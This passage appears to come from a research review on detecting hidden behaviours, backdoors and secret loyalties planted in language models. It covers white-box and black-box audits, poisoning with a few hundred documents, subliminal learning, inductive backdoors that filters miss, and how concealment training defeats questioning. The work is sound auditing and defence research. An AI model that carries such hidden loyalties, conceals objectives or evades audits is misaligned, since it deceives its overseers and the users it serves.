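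An audit can also fail because the target model doesn't reliably show the behaviour it was trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning (2026)* screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B. Only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of the cases meant to elicit it and clearly more often than the original Qwen, as the screening required. The paper's fine-tuning method worked on all seven, but these were the models that showed their behaviour most plainly.

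### Comparing activity before and after fine-tuning

When an auditor has the original model, subtracting its activity from the suspect's can reveal what the fine-tuning was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this works even on text unrelated to the planted behaviour. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and calculated the average difference at each of the first five tokens,

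$$\bar\delta_j = \operatorname{avg}\left(h_j^{\text{suspect}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right).$$

They then translated $\bar\delta_j$ into words in two ways. First, they inserted it into the model's activity on a simple repetition prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. Second, they added a multiple of it to the suspect's activity as it answered everyday requests. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the first method gave tokens such as "Culinary". With the second method, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with the start of a cake recipe.

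The researchers tested 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. An agent based on GPT-5 that had these results, and could send five prompts to each model, identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to find, with the first agent scoring at least four out of five for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

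Minder and colleagues think that a model trained on cakes carries traces of cakes when it reads about something else because it has overfitted. Every training example was about baking, so the model could reduce its errors by always favouring baking-related predictions. When they replaced the activity along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's, predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse. In two of the three models tested, predictions on ordinary text became better, as overfitting would imply.

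The traces were weaker when the training data was less uniform. When the data contained equal amounts of ordinary text and planted documents, no agent averaged more than two points out of five, although the models had also learned the false facts somewhat less well. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

### Describing activity in words

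Karvonen and others have trained language models to do the reading. An *activation oracle* is a copy of a language model trained to take another model's activity as input, along with a question in plain English, and to answer the question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, inserted the activity $v$ at a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt by changing the oracle's own activity there from $h$ to

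$$h' = h + \|h\|\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

so that the addition always has the same size as what was there before. The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds. It answered questions about a model's instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicted the words that came before or after the activity it was given. All of the activity came from the original model, so the oracle had no practice with planted behaviour.

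The researchers then applied oracles to models that had been trained to keep secrets. One set of models helps users guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. For models that followed a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method. When the oracle received the difference between a fine-tuned model's activity and the original's, it did about as well as the method of Minder and colleagues and didn't need to be adjusted for each model.

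An oracle always answers, even when the activity doesn't contain the answer, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses wrongly. *Building Better Activation Oracles (2026)* points out that an oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activity and answer from that. Such an oracle would add nothing to an audit, because someone could answer the same way by reading the conversation. The secret-word test avoids this problem because the word doesn't appear in the text. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests of their own oracles, simple rewordings of the question also changed scores by up to ten percentage points.

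Their alternative, the *natural language autoencoder*, does not need a question. One model turns the activity $h$ into a description $z$, and a second model tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$ alone. Training reduces the average of

$$\|h - \text{rebuilt}(z)\|^2,$$

so a description earns a better score the more of the activity it preserves. Nobody has to know what the activity means in order to train it.

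On the Marks game, agents with this tool found the hidden objective without access to the model's training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the description of the model's activity at that point included the phrase "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. The result depended on which layer the researchers examined, since descriptions of a later layer included individual biases but never the idea that connects them.

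These descriptions also contain false statements. They tend to get the theme right but the details wrong, for example by naming a king the text never mentions, so the researchers trust claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which a judge rewarded true statements. Their tests on Qwen3-8B also showed that the descriptions can contain information the model does not report. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen identified a writer's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from descriptions of its own activity than from the text itself.

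Other abilities did not improve. For example, neither longer training nor a better design helped on a test of identifying whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a model's activity may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. This would seriously limit audits, because a hidden disposition is largely a matter of what a model would do when its activation condition is met.

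### Are planted behaviours easier to find than real ones?

The experiments suggest that many test models are unusually easy to audit. Training on a narrow subject left traces that broad training did not, and models trained on descriptions of their own behaviour were the easiest to audit. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose behaviour emerged more diffusely.

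This matters more for accidental misalignment than for secret loyalties. A secret loyalty is by definition something a person installed, so traces of installation are legitimate evidence. An attacker who fine-tuned a finished model on a single theme might leave the traces that Minder and colleagues describe. Someone who influenced a developer's main training would be working with far more varied data, and the results from broad training suggest that the same method could find nothing there.

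Researchers have had a few successes with behaviour that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. Descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it had inferred the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. According to Bazzani and Mossing, descriptions of Claude Opus 4.8's activity during training showed the model apparently reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

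The Russian case is strong evidence because the researchers confirmed the explanation independently. But the strange behaviour was already visible, and the tool only helped explain it. Cases like these also can't provide a success rate, since nobody knows how many hidden behaviours the same audits missed.

### When there is no original model

Without the original model, an auditor cannot calculate $\bar\delta$ and so cannot use the method that did best on narrowly trained models. An earlier ancestor may be enough. Minder and colleagues compared some of their models with the base model from before chat training, and their agent did about as well as it did with the immediate predecessor. An ancestor would not help if it already had the hidden disposition.

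Several other tools also depend on the original model, though less obviously. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the original model's activity, and the sparse autoencoders in AuditBench came from the original Llama. Linear probes and natural language autoencoders need only the suspect model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their natural language autoencoder from copies of the suspect model, and its descriptions still revealed the objective even though the copies had been through the same concealment training.

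*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models (2026)* tries to use a panel of other models in place of the original. The method measures how much of the suspect model's activity the panel's features can explain, then trains a sparse autoencoder on the rest. The researchers planted three objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. In all six runs, the feature that matched the planted objective ranked first.

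That ranking compared conversations where the model pursued the objective with conversations where it did not, so the researchers had to know the objective beforehand. They had also chosen objectives that no model in the panel shared. Every model in the panel could have some preference for the same real country or company, and the method would then subtract part of the evidence.

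## Do audits find a secret loyalty?

An auditor might trigger many of the AuditBench behaviours by chance. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted in three Qwen models is harder to trigger this way, because it appears only when a user holds extreme views that, if acted on, would help a particular politician. They tested whether auditors with black-box access could find it, and how much the auditors had to know beforehand.

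The models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, showed the loyalty in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition and rarely in the others. The language model used to classify these conversations tended to overcount loyalty. The researchers checked 14 of its positive verdicts by hand and agreed with 12, so the true rates may be nearer 60%.

### Questions at five levels of knowledge

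The auditors used five static techniques, meaning fixed prompts that do not adapt to the model's replies:

- *Direct interrogation* asks the model whom it serves, when, and what it does for them.
- An *assistant prefill* supplies the first words of a confession and lets the model finish it.
- A *scratchpad prefill* does the same in what looks like the model's private notes.
- *Base-model generation* drops the chat format and has the model continue a text such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to".
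- *Model-completed user turns* start with one message from the auditor, after which the model writes both sides of the conversation.

Each technique used ten prompts at each level of knowledge, and each model answered each prompt three times. Petri, an AI agent that invents scenarios and plays the user, also held 20 conversations with each model at each level. The table combines the results for the three main models.

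| Level | What the auditor knows | Static answers that revealed the loyalty | Petri conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 | Loyal behaviour never appeared |
| 2 | Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0 of 450 | Loyal behaviour never appeared |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0 of 450 | Loyal behaviour never appeared |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician | 21 of 450 | Scores close to the original models' |
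| 5 | All of the above | 52 of 450 | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% |

At level 4, individual techniques succeeded between 0% and 17% of the time. Direct interrogation did best overall, with three, five and three successes out of 30 on the three models, while neither kind of prefill had any. Five successes out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 34%, so the samples are too small to tell which model or technique is better. In one success, the auditor said it knew about the politician and asked the largest model what activated the loyalty. The model offered to help, then wrote a user's request for concrete plans and answered it with operational advice.

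These percentages count single answers. An auditor who used all five techniques at level 4 would have had seven, five and nine hits on the three models, and none on the original Qwen models. But Lamerton and Roger could recognise the hits because they knew what they had planted. Models under this kind of questioning often invent secret loyalties, so a confession counted only if it gave the right politician, condition and behaviour. An auditor who didn't know these details would have needed another way to tell real confessions from invented ones. The researchers report that 71 of the 106 answers their judging model flagged were real hits, but the counts in their results add up to 103, so the exact share of false flags is uncertain.

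The strict rule could also hide useful leads. An answer that named the right politician but the wrong condition scored zero, although a real auditor might have followed it up.

Prefilling worked better on other secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), where it was the most effective approach in two of three settings. Those secrets were facts, such as the user's gender, that a model can state in a word. The loyal Qwen models had instead learned a way of acting in conversation, so they may have had no such fact to reveal. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar difference in AuditBench. Before any concealment training, all the models trained on documents about their behaviour confessed frequently, but most of those trained on example conversations did not confess reliably.

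A more thorough auditor might still have done better at levels 1 to 3. The audit used ten handwritten prompts per technique, which is closer to the unbatched tools in AuditBench than to the batched ones, and the unbatched tools were no better than ordinary chat.

Some other planted loyalties have also been easier to detect. xero91's *Secret-loyalty model organisms* describes ten loyal versions of the smallest Qwen model, made for a July 2026 hackathon run by Apart Research. The principals include nation-states, corporations and an AI company executive. The highest black-box detection rate for each model ranged from 20% to 80%. Each model slants its answers on a particular topic, which an auditor is more likely to raise than a plan for political violence. But every rate is a multiple of 20%, which suggests about five attempts per model. xero91 also lists no false-alarm rates for the matched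 clean models.

### Why partial knowledge did not help Petri

The loyalty became visible only when Petri was told both to play an extremist and which politician to support. At level 3, it was told to play an extremist who wanted to help someone, but not whom. A wrong guess revealed nothing, because the main models almost never responded to supporters of other politicians. At level 4, Petri was told which politician but not that the user had to be an extremist, and most questions about a politician do not come from extremists.

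Even then, the results were hard to interpret. The untrained models also gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts, and the smallest did so more often than its trained version. A model with weak safeguards may help any extremist who is insistent enough, whoever the extremist supports. Petri's automated scores, which rate qualities such as how concerning a conversation is, did not consistently distinguish the trained 7-billion-parameter model from the untrained one.

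Lamerton and Roger also made three versions of that model with smaller shares of poisoned examples in the training data (12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%). These versions still showed the loyalty in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of test conversations that met the condition. Petri, when given the politician, the condition and the behaviour, elicited it in zero, three and zero of 20 conversations, so an auditor relying on those results would have cleared two of the three versions.

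The researchers' explanation is that the loyalty is very narrow and does not activate reliably in conversations unlike those used in training. They expect an attacker with better data could make it activate more reliably in such conversations. A more reliable loyalty would be more useful to its principal, but an auditor who had guessed the condition could also confirm it more easily.

Misfires should give auditors more leads, but only if their prompts come close to the triggering condition, and general questions about hidden objectives do not. The version of the 7-billion-parameter model trained without near-miss examples misfired often. It encouraged the user in 39% of conversations where an extremist wanted to act *against* the politician, and in nine of 17 conversations about one of his peers. Yet the static techniques found nothing at levels 1 to 3 in 450 answers from this model either.

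### Swapping the politician's name

The false positives on untrained models suggest a better test, in which an auditor runs the same scenario several times and changes only the name of the person who would benefit. A loyal model should favour one name, unlike a model that helps every extremist.

Lamerton and Roger ran Petri on the trained 7-billion-parameter model with the names of four other politicians for comparison, using 20 conversations for each name. The real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores when they gave Petri full details of the condition, but did not stand out when they gave it only the name.

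They also ran the swap with the static techniques at level 5, using 50 answers per name. The detection rate was 18% (nine hits) for the principal and 4% to 8% (two to four hits) for the others. If there were no real difference, a gap as large as nine against four would occur by chance about one time in four. A real difference is more plausible because all four comparisons differ in the same direction and the much larger selectivity tests agree with them.

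Ordinary training text can also produce such a gap, so the ideal test would be to run the same swap on the original model and compare the two results. Lamerton and Roger report the swap only for the trained model.

*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes a similar test by a participant in the July hackathon, who audited a 7-billion-parameter model with a planted loyalty. The model denied the loyalty when asked directly. The participant then gave it business and legal scenarios that were identical except for the company names. It recommended strict scrutiny for one company and excused the other's market dominance. The account doesn't report how often this happened or how a model without the planted loyalty answered, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works.

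### Checking the training data

The most successful test in the experiment examined the training data instead of questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each diluted training set and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each conversation was. They gave it no information about the politician or the condition.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
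|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Five out of seven is compatible with a true share between 36% and 92%, and one out of three with a share between 6% and 79%. These samples are too small to establish that the monitor's flags became less accurate as the poison became rarer, although one would expect this. The researchers point out that a single correct flag could be enough to start an investigation.

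A rough estimate from these results suggests that most of the monitor's flags would be wrong if poisoned conversations were rarer. The three samples should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations and 278 harmless ones. The monitor gave its top rating to nine of the poisoned conversations (about 40%) and six of the harmless ones (about 2%). If these rates held for a million conversations of which 1,000 were poisoned, the monitor would flag about 400 poisoned conversations and 20,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 50 would be correct, so investigators would need a second filter.

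The poisoned data in this experiment was also easy to notice, because it showed an assistant encouraging political violence. Data that trains a model to recommend one supplier slightly too often would contain nothing so alarming, and Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could write data that the monitor misses. They conclude that auditors will probably need data monitoring and white-box methods as well as questioning.

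### What a full search would cost

In principle, an auditor who knows neither the principal nor the condition can try every combination. Suppose that there are 50 plausible principals and 200 plausible activation conditions, and that each combination needs 20 conversations, as in the Petri tests. The total is

$$50 \times 200 \times 20 = 200{,}000 \text{ audits}.$$

The numbers of principals and conditions are only illustrative, but the results at levels 3 and 4 show why they have to be multiplied. Petri found the loyalty only when it had both the principal and the condition, so an auditor has to test them together. If an auditor could find the principal without knowing the condition, and then find the condition separately, $(50 + 200) \times 20 = 5{,}000$ audits would be enough.

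Lamerton and Roger call a brute-force search computationally prohibitive even for a moderately broad set of possibilities, but whether it is prohibitive depends on the auditor's budget. If each conversation cost a dollar to run and judge, the search would cost $200,000, which a leading AI company could afford but most of its customers could not.

Telling real effects from chance may be harder than paying for the conversations. With 10,000 combinations, a test at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 500 by chance. Twenty conversations per combination may also be too few to identify the right one. If the model showed the behaviour in 50% of conversations about the true principal and 20% of those about another name, the auditor would expect to see ten cases against four, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The auditor would have to retest the most suspicious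 combinations with many more conversations, and the search would still fail if the real condition was not on the list.

The researchers suggest starting with the most likely principals and grouping similar conditions together. The static techniques might also provide a first pass that takes little compute, since they produced some hits when the auditor knew only the politician. Running all 150 prompts, including repeats, for each of 50 names would take 7,500 short answers. Whether this would work depends on how many hits the wrong names produce when the auditor knows that little, which the experiment did not measure.

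### Reading the activity of a loyal model

All of these audits except the data check relied on the model's outputs. Hackathon participants also tried white-box methods on planted loyalties. In *LoyalLens*, 2vane trained pairs of small models on data that differed in only about 120 tokens of the answers, which favoured a fictional principal for one model and were neutral for the other. A linear probe distinguished the internal activity of the two models with an AUROC of 1.00, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. This result held for both a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion.

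The probe needs a clean model that matches the suspect in almost every detail. An auditor who receives a finished model does not have one, and so cannot use the probe to avoid searching for an activation condition. The probe's direction for one principal also did not work for another. 2vane contrasts the probe's perfect score with the 0% detection rate of black-box audits at levels 1 to 3, but the comparison is unfair because the black-box auditors had no matched model and faced a different loyalty with a much narrower condition.

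The training data was so closely matched that a difference in subject matter cannot explain the result. But the probe may not be detecting loyalty itself, since changing 120 tokens in some harmless way might make two models just as easy to tell apart. The result fits the earlier finding that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces on unrelated text.

2vane also measured what kind of preference the models had learned. It gave them a series of decisions to separate a constant bias toward the principal from any tendency to favour the principal more when more was at stake. The models showed only the constant bias, so by this measure they favoured the principal without treating the principal's interests as a reason to act.

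Evidence from other hidden behaviours leaves it unclear how much white-box access would help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the results of comparing probes with black-box monitors as mixed, and cites a test in which probes were ineffective on a model with a hidden goal.

### Are loyalties easier to find than other hidden goals?

There is serious disagreement about whether audits can find a secret loyalty. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that scanners which reconstruct triggers are insufficient, because a loyal model acts whenever it judges that conditions are favourable, so no fixed pattern links its inputs to its harmful outputs. The level 3 results lend this some support, since auditors found nothing even when they had a description of the condition. But the loyalty in that test had a condition its makers could write down. *A research agenda for secret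 loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when to act, so nobody has tested audits against the kind of loyalty the first essay mainly warns about.

The essay also suggests that white-box methods might detect a model considering an action it does not take. The small models in *LoyalLens* are a reason for caution, because a model that has only a bias and does not weigh what is at stake may have no such deliberation to detect. More capable models with broader loyalties might deliberate.

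A counterargument is that auditors can work through a short list of plausible principals. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* lists several tests that use such a list. For example, an auditor could measure the probability the model assigns to each candidate's name after the words "my secret loyalty is to", or claim to be each candidate in turn and see whether the model becomes more likely to help with harmful requests.

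Base-model generation was close to the first of these tests, and it revealed nothing until the auditor supplied the politician's name. It was a crude version because the auditors only read sampled text. Comparing each name's probability with its probability in the original model could reveal a much smaller shift. Claiming to be the politician would probably not have helped, since the loyalty was activated by the user's extremism, not their identity. Impersonation would be better suited to a model that takes orders from its principal. Such a model needs some way to recognise the principal, which the essay points out auditors could exploit.

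Knowing the principal helped only a little. It raised the static hit rate from zero to about 5% and made no clear difference to Petri. A short list of principals makes the search possible, but still hard. In the illustrative search, halving the list to 25 would still leave 100,000 audits, because most of the difficulty lies in the conditions.

Another argument for optimism is that one successful detection exposes the principal. A person caught planting a loyalty can lose their career or go to prison, whereas accidental misalignment can return in the next training run even after it is detected. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that this prospect of punishment could deter attackers. Deterrence depends on how likely detection is, so black-box audits that find nothing without the principal's name deter very little.

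It also depends on accusations being reliable. An auditor who tested only the smallest original Qwen model with Petri would have seen behaviour that looked loyal in most conversations, and might have accused a politician of planting a loyalty in a model that nobody had tampered with. Someone could also discredit a rival by planting a loyalty to him. The essay adds that if accidental loyalties turn out to be common, deliberate ones will be easier to pass off as accidents.

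According to the essay, an attacker who knows which techniques an auditor uses can also keep refining a model until it passes the audit, which ordinary training does not do. Lamerton and Roger describe no such refinement against their own audits, so the zeros at levels 1 to 3 came from a loyalty that nobody had adapted to the tests.

The experiment did not test the proposal to have models from different companies check one another's work. This approach avoids the auditors' main difficulty, guessing the activation condition, because real users supply it. A second model reading the conversations would also have a good chance of flagging encouragement of political violence, even if it had no information about the politician.

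Cross-checking looks much weaker against favouritism that stays within the range of normal opinion, such as the subtle preference for Russia's interests in some AuditBench models. Models without a secret loyalty also give different answers about foreign policy if they come from different companies, so a different answer from a second model would be poor evidence of a loyalty. The defender would have to compare many answers and check whether they consistently favour one country, which again requires a list of principals to test.

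## Can the training data and process reveal what was installed?

Attackers usually plant hidden dispositions through training data, so a developer who has kept that data may not have to guess the trigger or the principal to find the poison. In Lamerton and Roger's loyalty experiments, a small language model flagged poisoned conversations without being told the trigger or the principal. But at least 3% of each dataset was poisoned, and the poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence. An attacker may need much less poisoned data, and it may look harmless.

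### A few hundred documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs, using 72 language models trained from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the rest on about 10 or 40. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured this by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise above 50 as a success.

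The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, which raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a smaller share of the training data for larger models. The table gives this share for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
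| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

An earlier study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For the largest model here, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the dataset. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

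Gibberish is a very simple payload, which the researchers chose because they could measure it without further training. They leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent that does harm only in certain contexts, would take more data. They also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. A broad secret loyalty requires a model to work out what would help its principal, and these experiments give no evidence that 250 documents could teach that.

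Getting text into the training data may be the easier part of an attack. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of one common pretraining dataset. Text that Pliny the Liberator placed in public code repositories also reportedly reached the training data of DeepSeek R1, and Banerjee and Aarne stress that he acted alone. But their account gives no success rate and no comparison with a model trained without his text, so the case is evidence that this route exists but provides little evidence of how reliable it is.

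### What a filter can see

A developer can try to filter out poisoned documents before training. If a filter catches a share $t$ of them and the attacker needs $m$ to get through, the attacker must plant about

$$\frac{m}{1-t}$$

documents. For $m = 250$, a filter that catches 99% raises the number to 25,000, and one that catches 99.9% raises it to 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. Even with the better filter, they find, the attacker would need only 0.00029% of the data, and they conclude that filters must be extraordinarily accurate. This seems too pessimistic about imperfect filters. Planting 250,000 documents is a much larger operation than planting 250, and it gives the developer many more chances to notice a common source.

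False alarms matter less for removing poison than for discovering an attack. Suppose the 13-billion-parameter model's data consisted of 260 million documents, and a filter wrongly flagged 1% of them. The developer could probably discard those 2.6 million documents without much loss, but nobody could read them all to find out whether 250 came from an attacker.

The calculation also assumes that a poisoned document contains something a filter can recognise. This may not be true in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. As *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes, a teacher model with some trait, such as a love of cats, responds to unrelated requests, and a student model fine-tuned on the responses acquires the trait. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which the student came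 to like owls after fine-tuning on strings of random numbers, so a filter would have had only numbers to examine.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation for how a student model picks up a trait from its teacher's output. The trait corresponds to a push in one direction in the teacher's internal activity, and the student learns the same push. The student learned this direction even when the trait did not show in its answers. Comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning might therefore reveal more than reading the training data.

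Subliminal learning works most consistently when teacher and student come from the same original model. When researchers trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the effect does not occur reliably for all biases, models and training choices. Demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds the effect in models that process images, where it also grows with the amount of teacher data. An outsider with a few hundred web pages could not meet these conditions, but a supplier of synthetic training data might.

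Draganov and colleagues showed that a similar effect can pass between unrelated models. They instructed teacher models to favour a target while writing short answers to ordinary requests, and the answers contained no obvious reference to the target. They then fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked each one 50 questions about its favourite person, religion or country, depending on the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named it after various defences.

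| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% of the data at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| A judge model that knew the attack and the target | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| A classifier trained on real poisoned examples | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

The judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, so nearly all of them stayed in the training data. Paraphrasing more than halved the rate for three of the four targets on this model, although Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the strongest defences marginal. The higher figure for the United Kingdom could be due to chance, since there were only 50 questions.

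This attack depends on the share of poisoned data, unlike the one Souly and colleagues studied. When 40% of the data was poisoned, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, and the datasets behind the table were entirely poisoned. An attacker would therefore need to control much of a fine-tuning dataset, and a developer could weaken the effect by mixing in data from elsewhere. The payload, naming a favourite country, is also much milder than acting for that country's government, and the researchers did not test payloads such as flawed code.

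Questioning the finished model worked better than reading the data. Based on answers to direct questions, a judge said something was off in every evaluation of the pro-Reagan models, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. But direct questions worked much less well on a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Reagan made the model favour Catholicism.

Betley and colleagues (2025) described *inductive backdoors*, whose triggers need not appear in the training data. Suppose a model is trained on examples to answer in the style of whoever led a country in 1990, 2000 and 2010. If a user then gives the year as 2020, the model may imitate that year's leader, using what it learned in earlier training. Neither the year 2020 nor that leader's name appears in the examples, so no filter could find them there. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a related effect in which the trigger and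 the behaviour appeared only in stories about fictional people, but the model itself behaved the same way when given the trigger. In one experiment, 100 stories, or 1.7% of the training data, were enough to cause this.

Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting inductive backdoors. However, when Draganov and colleagues gave a judge model a full description of the attack, it flagged every poisoned example in two datasets from the Betley paper and almost no clean ones. A simpler check for unusual word frequencies caught all of one dataset and none of the other, even though it could compare the data with a clean version. The data therefore contained a recognisable pattern, but a developer who did not already suspect the attack would have no such description to give the judge.

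### Tracing a behaviour to its source

A developer who has noticed a strange behaviour can search the data for its cause, as researchers did when Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to English messages. Let $B(D)$ measure how strongly a model trained on dataset $D$ shows the behaviour. The influence of a group of examples $G$ is then

$$I(G) = B(D) - B(D \setminus G),$$

where $D \setminus G$ is the dataset without that group. Retraining without $G$ measures this directly, but pretraining a large model again takes weeks or months. Influence estimates, also called data attribution, try to predict the result without retraining.

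Estimating the influence of one example at a time can miss a backdoor completely. If an attacker planted 500 documents and 250 are enough, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each one's estimated influence is near zero. Khaddaj and colleagues had this problem in one of their image experiments. An incomplete clean-up can fail for the same reason. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to install a backdoor, so the developer would have to find and remove 400 of the 500 to get down to that number.

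Data provenance, a record of where each item came from and what happened to it afterwards, lets developers test training data in groups. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the web address and date of collected text, the model that generated each synthetic example, and every filter or change the developer applied. Suppose a fine-tuning dataset came from 64 suppliers and one of them poisoned it. The developer could train a model on the data from half the suppliers, check for the installed behaviour, and keep halving the list of suspects. Six rounds would identify the supplier. The search could fail if several suppliers had each contributed some of the poison, because neither half might then contain enough to produce the behaviour.

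Provenance records can also expose poisoned data that looks innocent. In *Phantom Transfer*, the judge model found little wrong with the answers, but the teacher model that produced them had been explicitly instructed to favour the target. A complete record of how the answers were produced would include that instruction. If the data was bought, though, the record would have to come from the supplier, who may be the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne say further research is needed on how suppliers could give credible assurances.

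### Signed records and people who can override them

A record is useful only if an attacker cannot rewrite it. Developers can detect changes to a file with a cryptographic *hash*, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements that list the hashes of the data, along with the code, software versions and training settings, and link them to the hash of the finished model. A customer can then check that the statements apply to the exact file they downloaded.

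Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, and that frontier AI agents can spot such edits in the weights. If the original developer had signed the model, a hash check would also reveal the change, with no need to interpret the weights. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. A signature would not help if the developer had unknowingly trained on a poisoned dataset, because the signed file would already contain the backdoor. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) makes the same point about hashes of training data, which show which data a developer used but not whether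 it was clean.

Access controls are meant to stop insiders from tampering with the data or the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve any change to a dataset or filter and any release of a new model. Someone should also confirm that the model in use is the one that passed the audits, since an attacker could otherwise submit one model for audit and deploy another. To check that nobody has sabotaged a filter, developers can plant examples it should catch.

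These controls must also apply to executives. Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk, especially if AI systems loyal to them have replaced their staff. Requiring three approvals achieves little if one executive can dismiss all three approvers, or if all three are AI systems under that executive's control. At least one approver and one copy of the logs would have to be outside the executive's control, for example at an outside auditor. Current security falls well short of this. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

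### Proving that training ran as declared

A signed statement about a training run may still be false. To prove it, a developer has to show that the declared data and code really produced the weights. Each training step takes the current weights $\theta_i$, the internal state of the training algorithm $s_i$ and a batch of data $d_i$, and calculates

$$(\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i).$$

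Anyone who has these inputs can repeat the step and compare the result. But saving the weights at every step would take too much storage. For a 13-billion-parameter model with two bytes per weight, 100,000 steps would produce about 2.6 million gigabytes.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid this by storing a short fingerprint of the weights before and after each step, together with a hash of the data. Their system signs these records in a chain, so that nobody can change one without breaking the rest, and repeats a random 1% of steps as a check. If an attacker alters $k$ steps and the system checks each with probability $p$, the chance that it checks none of the altered steps is

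$$(1-p)^k.$$

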